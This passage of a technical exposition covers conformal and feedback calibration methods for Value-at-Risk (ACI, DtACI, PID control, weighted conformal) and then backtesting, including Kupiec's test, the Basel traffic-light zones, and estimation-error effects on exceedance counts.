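Here $I_t$ is one after an exceedance and zero otherwise, and γ is a step size. The bound for day $t$ uses the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha_t) \rceil$, so a lower working level gives a higher bound. An exceedance lowers the working level by $\gamma(1-\alpha)$, and a day without one raises it by $\gamma\alpha$.

The table follows a 99% VaR with 500 calibration scores and γ = 0.005, the step size in Gibbs and Candès's experiments.

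| Situation | Working level | Score the rule picks |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 5th largest |
| After one exceedance | 0.505% | 2nd largest |
| After a second exceedance the next day | 0.01% | None (infinite bound) |
| After 38 more days | 0.20% | Largest |
| After 250 days from the start without an exceedance | 2.25% | 11th largest |

After one exceedance, the working level takes 99 days without another to recover. Two exceedances in a row make the bound infinite for 38 trading days, nearly two months. Gibbs and Candès use the ordinary empirical quantile, without the $n+1$, so in their version the bound after two exceedances is the largest score. A third exceedance would then take the working level below zero and make the bound infinite for 97 days.

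In the last row, a year without exceedances lowers the bound to the 11th largest score, so the bank may enter a crisis with less protection than ordinary split conformal calibration would give.

### Why the exceedance rate converges

Adding up the updates from day 1 to day $T$ gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - I_t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

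The average exceedance rate can therefore be far from α only if the working level has moved far from its starting point, and there are limits to how far it can move. When it is below zero, the bound is infinite, so no exceedance can occur and the level rises. When it is above one, the bound is minus infinity, so an exceedance is certain and the level falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. It follows that

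$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The proof makes no assumption about the losses, which may cluster, drift or jump in any way.

In the example, the right-hand side is $199/T$. After 1,000 days this allows a gap of 20 percentage points, which sounds useless for a 1% target. But the two directions are very different. The working level starts at 1% and never falls as low as −0.5%, so the number of exceedances is always less than

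$$\alpha T + \frac{\alpha_1 + \gamma}{\gamma} = \alpha T + 3.$$

That means fewer than 13 exceedances in 1,000 days, whatever the market does. But the working level can also climb from 1% to just over 100%, so the proof does not rule out having no exceedances in the first 19,900 days, or about 80 years. ACI therefore protects a bank well against too many exceedances but hardly at all against a needlessly high bound.

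The protection also depends on infinite bounds, which no bank can hold capital against. Replacing an infinite bound with the largest past score gives a usable number, but exceedances can then occur when the working level is already below zero, so the proof no longer holds.

### Choosing the step size

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on intervals with a 10% target, where a step size γ of 0.005 lowers the working level only slightly after a miss, from 10% to 9.55%. With a 1% target, the same step size halves the level. Dividing γ by ten makes the correction mild again, from 1% to 0.95%, but raises the limit on extra exceedances from 3 to 21.

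In theory, the step size should grow with the square root of how fast the ideal working level moves, but nobody knows that speed in advance. Gibbs and Candès derived this rule under simplifying assumptions, including that the score function and the reference set of scores never change.

Their main experiment used GARCH models to build 90% intervals for the squared daily returns of 12 stocks. They plotted four stocks for which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage over 500-day windows stayed within the range expected if misses were independent and occurred 10% of the time. Coverage swung much further from 90% when the errors were not divided by the forecast variance. Feedback therefore works best as a correction to a score that already allows for volatility. These 90% intervals are also much easier to calibrate than a 99% VaR.

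Bastani and co-authors raised the more basic objection that ACI may reach the right average coverage only by correcting its past mistakes, swinging between bounds that are too low and too high. Gibbs and Candès (2022) call this objection natural in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*.

The 2022 paper's answer is dynamically-tuned ACI, or DtACI, which learns the step size from the data:

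1. Run eight copies of ACI side by side, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128.
2. After each day, find the working level at which the bound would only just have covered the loss. Score each copy by the pinball loss between that level and its own.
3. Reduce the weight of copies with high penalties, then share out a small part of the total weight equally, so that every copy can recover.
4. Use the weighted average of the eight working levels for the next bound.

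The sharing in step 3 makes recent performance count most. In one simulation, where the market's shifts went from small to large and back, DtACI raised its average step size and then lowered it again. An earlier method that weighted all past performance equally raised its step size late and never lowered it. The theory limits DtACI's average error over any stretch of a chosen length, and the limit depends on how much the ideal level moved. But exact long-run coverage requires the method to adapt less and less over time. Gibbs and Candès advise against that and accept a small bias instead.

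The eight step sizes suit moderate targets better than extreme ones. At α = 1%, a single exceedance pushes four of the eight copies from their starting level to below zero.

### Conformal PID control

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) applies feedback to the correction itself instead of the working level. The name comes from engineering, where a PID controller combines proportional, integral and derivative terms. If $q_t$ is the amount added to the base forecast, the update is

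$$q_{t+1} = g_t + \eta(I_t - \alpha) + r_t\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t}(I_i - \alpha)\right).$$

In the simplest version, $g_t$ equals $q_t$ and the last term is zero. If η is 0.5 percentage points and α = 1%, an exceedance raises the bound by 0.495 points and any other day lowers it by 0.005. Apart from smoothing, this is the adaptive CAViaR rule. In practice η is usually a fraction of the range of recent scores, as *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) explains, so the steps grow when the errors grow.

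The last term depends on how far the number of exceedances so far is above the expected number. It is usually a tangent function, which is close to zero when the excess is small and, as *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2025) notes, becomes infinite when the excess is large. This again makes the bound infinite as a last resort.

In the full version, $g_t$ is a forecast of the next score's quantile based on trends, seasonal patterns or other predictors, so the bound can rise before an exceedance occurs. A forecaster has to choose several constants, which affect how quickly the bound responds and how wide it is. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) therefore combines several controllers, much as DtACI combines step sizes.

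### Giving some days more weight

A weighted method can adjust the forecast before the first exceedance. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) covers the case where the forecaster knows how the frequency of each kind of day has changed and can weight past days accordingly. Financial forecasters rarely know this. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) studied how much coverage a forecaster loses when the weights are only a sensible guess.

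Each past day gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and the coming day gets a weight of 1. Dividing by the total gives shares:

$$\tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1 + \sum_j w_j}.$$

The forecaster treats the unknown next score as infinite, sorts the scores and takes the smallest one at which the cumulative share reaches 1 − α. With equal weights of 1, this is split conformal calibration. Barber and colleagues prove that

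$$\Pr(L_{n+1} > \mathrm{VaR}^{\mathrm{cal}}_{n+1}) \le \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(S, S^{(i)}),$$

where $S$ is the sequence of scores including the next one, and $S^{(i)}$ is the same sequence with day $i$ and the next day swapped. The total-variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1. If the scores are exchangeable, every swap leaves the distribution unchanged and the extra term disappears, whatever the weights. Otherwise the forecaster should give low weights to days that differ most from tomorrow.

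The bound can be very loose. On the first day of the crisis in the opening example, with 500 equally weighted calm days, the upper bound on the chance of an exceedance is 60%, while the actual chance is 22%.

Weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ for each day further back are a natural choice. If the market changed abruptly $k$ days ago and the days since then are independent draws from one distribution, the extra term is at most $\rho^k$. If the market drifts so that each further day back adds at most ε to the distance from tomorrow's distribution, the extra term is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. A smaller ρ lowers both bounds.

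But a 99% VaR needs weights that decay slowly. With ρ = 0.99, the value in Barber and colleagues' experiments on 90% intervals, the weights including tomorrow's add up to less than 100 however long the record is. Tomorrow's infinite score therefore always has more than 1% of the total weight, so the 99% bound is infinite. With ρ = 0.998, the weights can add up to almost 500 and the bound is usually finite, but the guarantee after an abrupt change is very weak because $\rho^k$ stays above one percentage point for about 2,300 days, or nine years. Barber and colleagues warn that an additive loss of coverage can be a large increase in the error rate when α is tiny.

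Weighting helped in their experiments at the 90% level, but improving the base model helped more. On Australian electricity data, coverage was 85.2% with equal weights and 89.0% with declining ones, but the average interval was 7% wider. Giving recent observations more weight in the base model as well raised coverage to 89.3% and made the intervals 7% narrower than the original ones.

### Weighting by age and market conditions

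Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, designed weights specifically for VaR. A past day counts for more if it is recent and if market conditions resembled today's:

$$w_i(t) = e^{-\lambda(t-i)} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_t\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

The vector $z_t$ contains the volatility of the past 21 days and the average absolute return of the past five, both in standard-deviation units. A small $h$ makes the weights more selective, and an infinite $h$ leaves only the weighting by age.

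Suppose $\lambda = 0.002$, $h = 1$ and the market is turbulent. A calm day from a year ago, when market conditions were two standard deviations from today's, gets a weight of $e^{-0.5} \times e^{-2} = 0.08$. A day from three years ago with conditions just like today's gets $e^{-1.5} = 0.22$, almost three times as much. The correction can therefore rise as soon as measured volatility does, even if no loss has yet exceeded the bound.

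If $W_t$ is the sum of the past days' weights, Schmitt takes the weighted quantile of past scores at the level

$$\min\left\{1,\ (1-\alpha)\left(1 + \frac{1}{W_t}\right)\right\}.$$

Below the cap of 1, this is the same as Barber and colleagues' rule. The scores above the correction can have a total weight of at most $\alpha W_t - (1-\alpha)$. With 500 equal weights, this limit is 4.01, so four scores can lie above the correction, which is the fifth largest as before. With weighting by age alone and λ = 0.002, $W_t$ is 316 and the limit is 2.17, so three very large losses in the past week would be enough to set the correction, instead of five.

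Selective weights have a cost, which the effective sample size measures:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 500 for 500 equal weights. Weighting by age reduces it to 462 at λ = 0.002 and to 197 at λ = 0.01. The quantile estimate becomes noisier as $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ falls, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}$. When $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ drops below a set minimum, Schmitt ignores market similarity for that day and weights by age alone.

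The guarantee may not apply even when the effective sample size is high. At λ = 0.01, the total weight is 98.8, just under the 99 needed for a finite 99% bound in Barber and colleagues' method. Schmitt then caps the bound at the largest score in the window, although the theorem would require an infinite bound. The same can happen in a crisis unlike any day in the window, because every similarity weight is then small.

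Schmitt's theorem says that, given the path of market conditions, the chance of an exceedance is at most α plus

$$2L_z \sum_i \bar w_i \lVert z_i - z_t\rVert + 2L_t \sum_i \bar w_i\,(t-i), \qquad \bar w_i = \frac{w_i}{W_t + 1}.$$

The constants $L_z$ and $L_t$ limit how fast the distribution of scores changes with market conditions and with time. A smaller $h$ reduces the first sum, and a larger λ reduces the second. The constants are unknown, and even small values matter at 99%. If $L_t$ is 0.0001 and the average weighted age of the scores is 150 days, the second term alone allows about three extra percentage points.

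The theorem also assumes that the scores are independent once the path of market conditions is known. This can't hold exactly for Schmitt's measures of market conditions, which are calculated from the same returns as the scores. For example, the daily change in the five-day average depends only on the sizes of the newest return and the one that drops out. The formula is therefore more useful for choosing weights than for guaranteeing the coverage of a particular VaR. In Schmitt's tests, weighting by market similarity improved coverage under stress mainly for base forecasters that adapt slowly.

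Weighted methods also lack ACI's long-run guarantee. If the weights are poor and the base forecast stays too low, the exceedance rate can remain above α indefinitely.

### Perfect coverage from useless bounds

A forecaster who knows nothing about the market can achieve long-run coverage with bounds that contain no information about risk. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, give a construction that uses only random numbers. In a version for 99% VaR, the bank draws a number each morning and issues an infinite bound with probability 99% or a bound of minus infinity with probability 1%. Before each day's draw, the chance of an exceedance is exactly 1%, and the long-run rate converges to 1%.

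ACI with a very large step size behaves similarly. If γ = 1, an exceedance at a working level of 1% produces an infinite bound for the next 98 days. The summation proof still holds for this step size and gives an even tighter limit on extra exceedances. A reviewer reading a coverage test should therefore treat a good exceedance rate as weak evidence for a feedback method.

Liang and colleagues propose a stricter measure. For each day, take the chance of an exceedance given the past data and any random draw the method has made, and record its distance from α. The sum of these distances is the training-conditional regret:

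$$\mathrm{regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E\,\bigl|\Pr(L_t > \mathrm{VaR}_t \mid \text{past data, random draws}) - \alpha\bigr|.$$

In the random construction, the distance is 1 point on days with an infinite bound and 99 points on other days. Because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel, the average distance stays at 1.98 points. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, long-run coverage follows, but the converse is false.

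Bastani and co-authors instead proposed a method that aims for the right exceedance rate within each group of days that had the same threshold. This rules out the random construction, which would have no exceedances at one threshold and an exceedance every day at the other. But in Gibbs and Candès's simulations, the method adapted poorly when conditions changed.

To keep regret low, Liang and colleagues hold the threshold steady and restart the calibration when they detect a change. After each day, they compare the number of exceedances with $\alpha m$ for every stretch of $m$ days in the current round that ends with that day. They restart if the difference divided by $\sqrt{m}$ is too large for any stretch. They prove that, for independent data, no method using pretrained scores can achieve a lower order of regret, apart from logarithmic factors.

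The detector would need retuning for VaR. Liang and colleagues set the trigger at 4 in their experiments. If the exceedance rate jumped from 1% to 22%, the expected difference would take about 370 trading days to reach that trigger. Daily losses are also dependent, and they leave dependent data to future work.

### The price of a strict long-run guarantee

A forecaster may want both kinds of protection: accurate bounds if the data turn out to be independent draws from one distribution, and a limit on the long-run error if they don't. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out when the two conflict. They require that for every sequence of losses and every $T$,

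$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t - \alpha\right| \le \kappa\, T^{-\beta}.$$

A larger β is a stricter requirement. ACI with a constant step size meets it with β = 1, for a large enough κ.

To measure accuracy on independent data, Gui and colleagues compare each method with an ideal forecaster whose bound has exactly the right chance of an exceedance every day. They count the days on which a loss exceeds one of the two bounds but not the other. For split conformal prediction, the expected count grows like $\sqrt{T}$, because the method has to learn the quantile from a finite sample. No method can do better in general, even without a long-run requirement. With the requirement, the best achievable order is

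$$T^{\max\{1/2,\ \beta\}}.$$

The requirement therefore adds no errors in this sense when β is at most 1/2. A stricter requirement forces extra errors even if the forecaster knows the true distribution.

The reason is that the number of exceedances varies by chance even when every forecast is correct. Over $T$ independent days, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)T}$, or 3.1 for a 99% VaR over 1,000 days. When $T is large enough, a requirement with β above 1/2 allows less variation than this, so the forecaster has to issue wrong bounds on purpose to offset chance.

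Gui and colleagues attain the best order with truncated split conformal prediction. The forecaster keeps a running total of exceedances minus the number expected. On most days, the forecaster issues the usual split conformal bound. If one more exceedance would take the total above $\kappa t^{1-\beta}$, the forecaster issues an infinite bound. If a day without an exceedance would take the total below $-\kappa t^{1-\beta}$, the forecaster issues an empty prediction set, which for VaR means a bound of minus infinity.

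With κ = 0.5 and β = 1/2, the total may reach 15.8 after 1,000 days. That is five standard deviations for a correct bound, so the limit would almost never matter by then. If β = 1 instead, the total must always stay within half an exceedance of zero. The rule then gives an infinite bound on about 99 days in every 100 and forces an exceedance on the remaining day, as the random construction does, but on a schedule.

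ACI produces more disagreements than necessary. Gui and colleagues analysed a version that adjusts the score threshold directly, with bounded scores and step sizes that shrink like $t^{-(1-\beta)}$. The number of disagreements grows like $T^{(1+\beta)/2}$, which is faster than the best order for every β between 0 and 1. At β = 1/2, a record 100 times as long has about 32 times as many disagreements, compared with 10 times as many for the truncated method. ACI's threshold moves after every observation, even when there is nothing left to learn. Simulations with a 10% target and 250,000 time steps matched these rates.

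A bank has little reason to force exceedances when there are too few. Gui and colleagues extend their result to separate limits on too many and too few exceedances, and the looser limit determines the order. A strict limit on too many, with no limit on too few, would therefore leave the order at $\sqrt{T}$.

However, the truncated method would need adapting before it could forecast VaR in a crisis. Its usual bound weights all past scores equally, so after a long calm period it reacts slowly to a rise in volatility. Exceedances would accumulate until they used up the allowance, and then the bound would become infinite. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep bounds informative and responsive under drift while enforcing a long-run limit.

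### What no method can guarantee

Even with independent data and no drift, a distribution-free method cannot guarantee the right coverage at every level of volatility unless its bounds are infinite most of the time. This is a theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues, and it follows from a short argument.

A method that guarantees 99% coverage at each exact value of today's volatility, whatever the distribution of losses, must give an infinite bound with probability at least 99%. To see why, suppose that only one day in a million has volatility within some narrow range around 2%, and that a second market is identical to the real one except that every loss on those days equals a large amount $M$. With 500 past days, the chance that the data include any such day is at most 0.05%, so the forecaster can almost never tell the two markets apart. The guarantee also holds in the second market, so the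 bound at 2% volatility must be at least $M$ there with probability at least 99%. In the real market, that probability must then be at least 98.95%. We can make $M$ as large as we like, which makes the bound infinite, and the range as narrow as we like, which brings the probability back up to 99%.

A finite bound may still have the right conditional coverage in a particular market, but finite data can't guarantee it for all markets at once.

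Calibrating predefined groups of days separately still gives the intended coverage if the scores within each group are exchangeable, but small groups can have too little data. A separate 99% bound for days that follow an exceedance would need about 40 years of data, because there are only two or three such days a year.

Feedback can also control coverage within groups of days without exchangeability. If a bank keeps one ACI working level for calm days and another for turbulent days, and updates each only on its own days, the summation proof applies to both. With γ = 0.005 and a 1% target, 100 turbulent days would then have fewer than four exceedances, however the losses behaved. But the bounds would again become infinite when exceedances came close together.

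The forecaster has to assume something about the losses to get coverage that holds given more detailed information. Schmitt's weights rely on errors being similar in similar markets. A GARCH model requires much stronger assumptions, and if its equations and error distribution are right, its bound has exact coverage given all past losses.

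## Testing whether exceedances occur at the right rate

No method can guarantee the right coverage in every market, so a bank has to compare its past forecasts with the losses that followed. The simplest such backtest is to count the exceedances and test whether chance could explain the difference between that count and the expected number.

If every forecast was correct, each day had a chance α of an exceedance, whatever had happened before. The hits are then independent, and the number of exceedances $N$ in $T$ days follows a binomial distribution:

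$$\Pr(N = k) = \binom{T}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{T-k}.$$

This is the null hypothesis. It applies to any distribution of losses and any forecasting model, so a supervisor can test it without knowing or trusting the bank's model.

### Kupiec's test

The standard version of the test goes back to Kupiec's *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (1995). It compares how probable the observed hits are at the intended rate and at the rate that fits them best. If the daily chance of an exceedance is $p$, a particular sequence with $N$ exceedances has probability $p^N(1-p)^{T-N}$, which is largest at $\hat p = N/T$. The statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

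$$LR = 2\left[N\ln\frac{\hat p}{\alpha} + (T-N)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

$LR$ is zero when the observed rate equals α and grows as the observed rate moves away from α in either direction. If the forecasts are correct and $T$ is large, $LR$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. Such a variable exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a test at the 5% level rejects the forecasts when $LR$ is above 3.84.

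Two results from Schmitt's study of a US stock index show the test at work. The test period has 1,751 days, so a correct 99% VaR would have 17.5 exceedances on average. A GARCH model with Student-t errors had 34, which gives

$$LR = 2\,[34 \ln 1.942 + 1{,}717 \ln 0.9905] = 2\,[22.56 - 16.41] = 12.3.$$

A correct forecast would produce a value this large about once in 2,200 tests, so the test clearly rejects the model. After correction by ACI, the same model had 20 exceedances and a statistic of 0.34, far below 3.84. With 20 exceedances, the test would accept any rate between about 0.7% and 1.7%, so this result doesn't prove that the corrected forecast has a 1% exceedance rate.

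Some software replaces the likelihood ratio with a simpler statistic, the gap between $N$ and $\alpha T$ divided by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{T\alpha(1-\alpha)}$. Escanciano and Olmo (2007), in *Estimation risk effects on backtesting for parametric value-at-risk models*, treat the two as equivalent, which is right for large samples. But over 250 days at 99%, the likelihood ratio test accepts 1 to 6 exceedances and the simpler test accepts 0 to 5. A bank with six exceedances therefore passes the first test and fails the second, so its reviewer needs to know which one was used.

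### How little one year of data can show

A 99% VaR should have an average of 2.5 exceedances in a year of 250 days. A model passes Kupiec's test if it has between 1 and 6 exceedances in the year, and a model whose true exceedance rate is 2%, twice the intended rate, does so in 76% of years. The table shows how the test improves with more data. The last three columns give the chance that the test rejects a model with the stated true exceedance rate.

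| Days | Exceedances accepted | Chance of rejecting a correct model | True rate 1.5% | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1–6 | 9.5% | 11% | 24% | 63% |
| 500 | 2–9 | 7.1% | 23% | 54% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5–16 | 5.5% | 34% | 78% | Over 99% |
| 2,500 | 16–35 | 4.4% | 62% | 98% | Over 99% |

With one year of data, the test rejects a model with a 1.5% exceedance rate barely more often than it rejects a correct one. Even with ten years, it fails to reject such a model more than a third of the time. The third column shows that the chi-squared approximation is poor in short samples. Over 250 days, a test meant to reject 5% of correct models rejects 9.5%, mostly because a correct model has an 8.1% chance of no exceedances.

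The test is weak at 99% because so few exceedances are expected. If a bank tests its 95% VaR instead, a year should have 12.5 exceedances, and the test detects a doubling of the rate 88% of the time. It is therefore worth testing a less extreme level as well, but this can't replace the test at 99%, because a model with the wrong error distribution may overestimate risk at one level and underestimate it at the other.

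### One-sided and two-sided tests

Kupiec's test is two-sided, so it can reject a bound for being too high as well as too low. A one-sided test checks only whether the chance of an exceedance is above α. Its p-value is the binomial probability of at least as many exceedances as the bank had, so the test needs no chi-squared approximation. For the 34 exceedances in 1,751 days, this probability is about 0.03%.

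For a 99% VaR over 250 days, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects a model with six or more exceedances. It rejects a correct model 4.1% of the time and a model with a 2% exceedance rate 38% of the time, compared with 9.5% and 24% for the two-sided test. However, the one-sided test cannot detect a VaR that is too high, and the two-sided test often fails to detect one in short samples. With fewer than 192 days, the two-sided test accepts a 99% VaR even if there are no exceedances. With 250 days, if the true rate is 0.5%, it rejects the model less than a third of the time.

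Supervisors worry much more about underestimated risk than overestimated risk, as Wang (2023) notes in *E-backtesting*, so they use one-sided tests. A bank that understates its VaR may hold too little capital, and others may bear some of the cost if it fails. Overstating VaR hurts the bank itself, which holds idle capital or turns down trades, so it has reason to use a two-sided test even if its supervisor does not.

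A one-sided rule is also easy to pass with cautious forecasts. If losses are normally distributed, raising a correct 99% bound by 11% halves the exceedance rate. The chance of five or more exceedances in a year then falls from 10.8% to 0.9%.

### The Basel traffic light

International bank rules start to penalise a bank at five exceedances. The current rules are set out in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from January 2023. Although capital now depends on ES, the bank-wide backtest still compares one-day 99% VaR with the losses of the past 250 trading days. The number of exceedances determines which of three zones the bank falls into and the multiplier for its capital requirement.

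| Exceedances in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Increase over the green zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | None |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 33% |

In the red zone the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically and may bar the bank from using the model. The supervisor can also add to the multiplier for qualitative reasons.

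The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that there are three zones because no single cut-off gives both a low chance of rejecting a correct model and a low chance of accepting a bad one. The amber zone covers results that either kind of model could plausibly produce, and a bank whose results fall there can present more evidence. The table, calculated from the guidance's binomial probabilities, shows how often a model ends up in each zone.

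| True exceedance rate | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The guidance describes the chance of accepting an inaccurate model in the green zone as small. That is reasonable for models with an exceedance rate of 4% or 5%, but a model with twice the intended rate falls in the green zone in 44% of years. A red result is much more informative, because a correct model almost never produces one.

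The amber zone begins at the first number $k$ for which a correct model has at least a 95% chance of $k$ or fewer exceedances. Because that probability includes $k$ itself, a correct model lands outside green 10.8% of the time, not 5%. The red zone is defined in the same way with a threshold of 99.99%. Under these definitions, amber would start at 15 exceedances and red at 24 in a sample of 1,000 days. A model with a 2% exceedance rate would then land outside green 90% of the time, compared with 56% in a sample of 250 days.

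The multipliers are meant to raise a faulty model's VaR to the 99% standard. Five exceedances in 250 days is a rate of 2%, which suggests that the reported VaR is really a 98% VaR. With normal losses, the 99% quantile is 1.13 times the 98% quantile, which matches the increase in the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70. Ten exceedances is a rate of 4%, and the 99% quantile is 1.33 times the 96% quantile, which again matches the increase in the multiplier. Heavy-tailed losses need larger increases. For a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the 99% quantile is 1.22 times the 98% quantile, so the increase for five exceedances would be too small. According to the guidance, concern about heavy tails influenced the increments, but at five and ten exceedances they are almost exactly what normal losses imply.

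### What counts as an exceedance

A bank has to calculate two daily results. The actual result includes trades made during the day. For the hypothetical result, the bank revalues the previous evening's positions at the new prices, as if it had not traded. The bank counts exceedances separately for each result and reports the larger number.

Trading during the day can cause a loss beyond VaR even if the model is right about the positions it was given. The hypothetical result removes this effect, but the actual result can reveal volatility from trading that the model does not capture. Both exclude fees and commissions, because steady fee income could hide a faulty model. Reporting the larger of the two exceedance counts makes a false alarm somewhat more likely than the binomial probabilities suggest, since either count can exceed a limit.

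A day on which the bank cannot compute its VaR or its profit or loss counts as an exceedance. The supervisor may let the bank disregard an exceedance if the loss came from a risk factor with too little price data to model, provided the separate capital for that factor exceeds the whole loss. A bank with a loss of €1.5 million and a VaR of €1 million needs more than €1.5 million of this capital, not just the €0.5 million by which the loss exceeds VaR.

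The limits for individual trading desks are much looser and catch only gross failures. A desk must switch to the standardised approach, a capital formula set by regulators, if it has more than 12 exceedances at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5% within 12 months. A correct model produces 2.5 and 6.25 on average. It has about a two-in-a-million chance of breaking the 99% limit, but a model with a 5% exceedance rate stays within that limit 52% of the time. At 97.5%, a desk with a 10% rate, four times the intended one, stays within the limit about seven times in eight. Applying the bank-wide threshold of five exceedances to every desk would be too strict, because a bank with 50 correctly modelled desks should expect five or six of them to reach it each year.

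### Estimation error in the forecasts

Using the binomial distribution assumes that the bank knows the true quantile. In practice the bank estimates the quantile from past data, and if the estimate is low, every day in the test has too high a chance of an exceedance. The total number of exceedances therefore varies more than it would under the binomial distribution.

Escanciano and Olmo, in *Backtesting Parametric Value-at-Risk with Estimation Risk* (2007), worked out the size of this effect for a model estimated on $R$ days and tested on the next $P$. If the bank estimates the model once and never updates it, the variance of the exceedance count divided by $P$ approaches

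$$\alpha(1-\alpha) + \frac{P}{R}\,A V A',$$

where $V$ measures the uncertainty of the estimated parameters and $A$ measures how strongly the exceedance probability responds to them. The usual test includes only the first term. If the bank updates its estimates, a further term appears, because an exceedance in the test later becomes part of the data for estimation. This term can be negative and may outweigh the extra uncertainty.

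The formulas can be solved exactly for historical simulation with independent losses. The table gives the variance of the exceedance count relative to the binomial value, and the share of tests at the 5% level that would reject the forecasts in large samples even though the losses all come from one distribution.

| How the bank updates the quantile | Test as long as estimation window | Test four times as long |
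|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.0 (17% rejected) | 5.0 (38% rejected) |
| Daily, using all past data | 1.0 (5% rejected) | 1.0 (5% rejected) |
| Daily, using the last $R$ days | 0.67 (1.6% rejected) | 0.17 (almost none rejected) |

With a rolling window, a run of large losses raises the bound and makes further exceedances less likely. The count therefore stays closer to its target than a binomial count would, so passing the test is weak evidence of a good forecast. The evidence is even weaker for feedback methods. The earlier ACI example could have at most 12 exceedances in 1,000 days, and Kupiec's test accepts up to 16.

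Estimation error also affects tests of GARCH models. In Escanciano and Olmo's calculations for a GARCH(1,1) model estimated on 250 days and tested on 500 without updating the estimates, a 5% test of the 95% VaR rejected correct forecasts about 14% of the time. Testing a model on the data used to fit it makes the test reject too rarely. In their simulations of a GARCH-type model with 1,000 days, a 5% test rejected the 99% VaR in only 1.6% of samples and the 95% VaR in 0.5%.

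The test is unsuitable for judging whether historical simulation is the right model. Like the constant bound in the opening example, historical simulation can have the right long-run exceedance rate and still fail in turbulent months, and more data would not help the test detect this failure.

Escanciano and Olmo correct the test by replacing $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ with an estimate of the full variance. In their simulations, the corrected test's error rate was much closer to the nominal rate, but they warn that the large-sample theory is still a poor approximation at α = 1% for common sample lengths. At that level, a reviewer could instead simulate many samples of losses from the fitted model, repeat the estimation and testing on each, and see how much the number of exceedances varies.

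### Many tests and tuned models

A test at the 5% level rejects one correct forecast in 20, so a reviewer who runs many tests should expect some false alarms. If a bank tests 20 independent portfolios with correct models, the chance of at least one rejection is 64%. Correct forecasts for the 4,000 crypto-assets Fantazzini examined would still produce about 200 rejections per method and VaR level. Schmitt's main comparison has 42 combinations of method, base forecaster and VaR level, so about two would fail by chance even if all were correct.

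The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a 5% level becomes 0.25% for each test, which raises the critical value from 3.84 to 9.14. This limits the chance of any false rejection to about 5% at most, but it further weakens a test that already has little power. Results for different portfolios are also rarely independent, because one market crash can cause exceedances in all of them, so ten rejections may reflect losses from a single week.

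A bank that tries many models and reports the one with the best exceedance rate will often find one that passes by luck. Tuning on the test period is worse. A bank can multiply all its forecasts by a constant chosen so that almost any model has 17 or 18 exceedances in 1,751 days and a test statistic near zero, even if the bound is high on the wrong days. Schmitt avoided this by choosing the settings on data from 2011 to early 2018 and testing on later data, and then applied the index settings unchanged to 16 other portfolios. A bank that revises a model after a failed backtest needs new test data, because the old test period has become part of the fitting.

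### Overlapping horizons

Tests of VaR over longer horizons have very little data. A year contains only 25 separate ten-day periods, with an expected 0.25 exceedances of a 99% VaR. Starting a new ten-day period every day gives about ten times as many periods, but they overlap, so one crash can cause exceedances in ten of them. The number of exceedances then varies far more than a binomial count, although the average rate is still right. Escanciano and Olmo restrict their results for longer horizons to periods that do not overlap.

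The problem is most serious for European insurers, because the Solvency II capital rules use a one-year 99.5% VaR. Losses should exceed this level on average once in 200 years, so a proper test needs several times that much history. Loois, in *Backtesting Solvency II value-at-risk models using a rolling horizon*, found that using overlapping one-year periods can make an extreme event up to seven times as likely to appear in the data. A review of the rules for Dutch pension funds had concluded that the stress level for shares was too low because past losses had exceeded it too often. Loois showed that the overlap could explain the number of exceedances.

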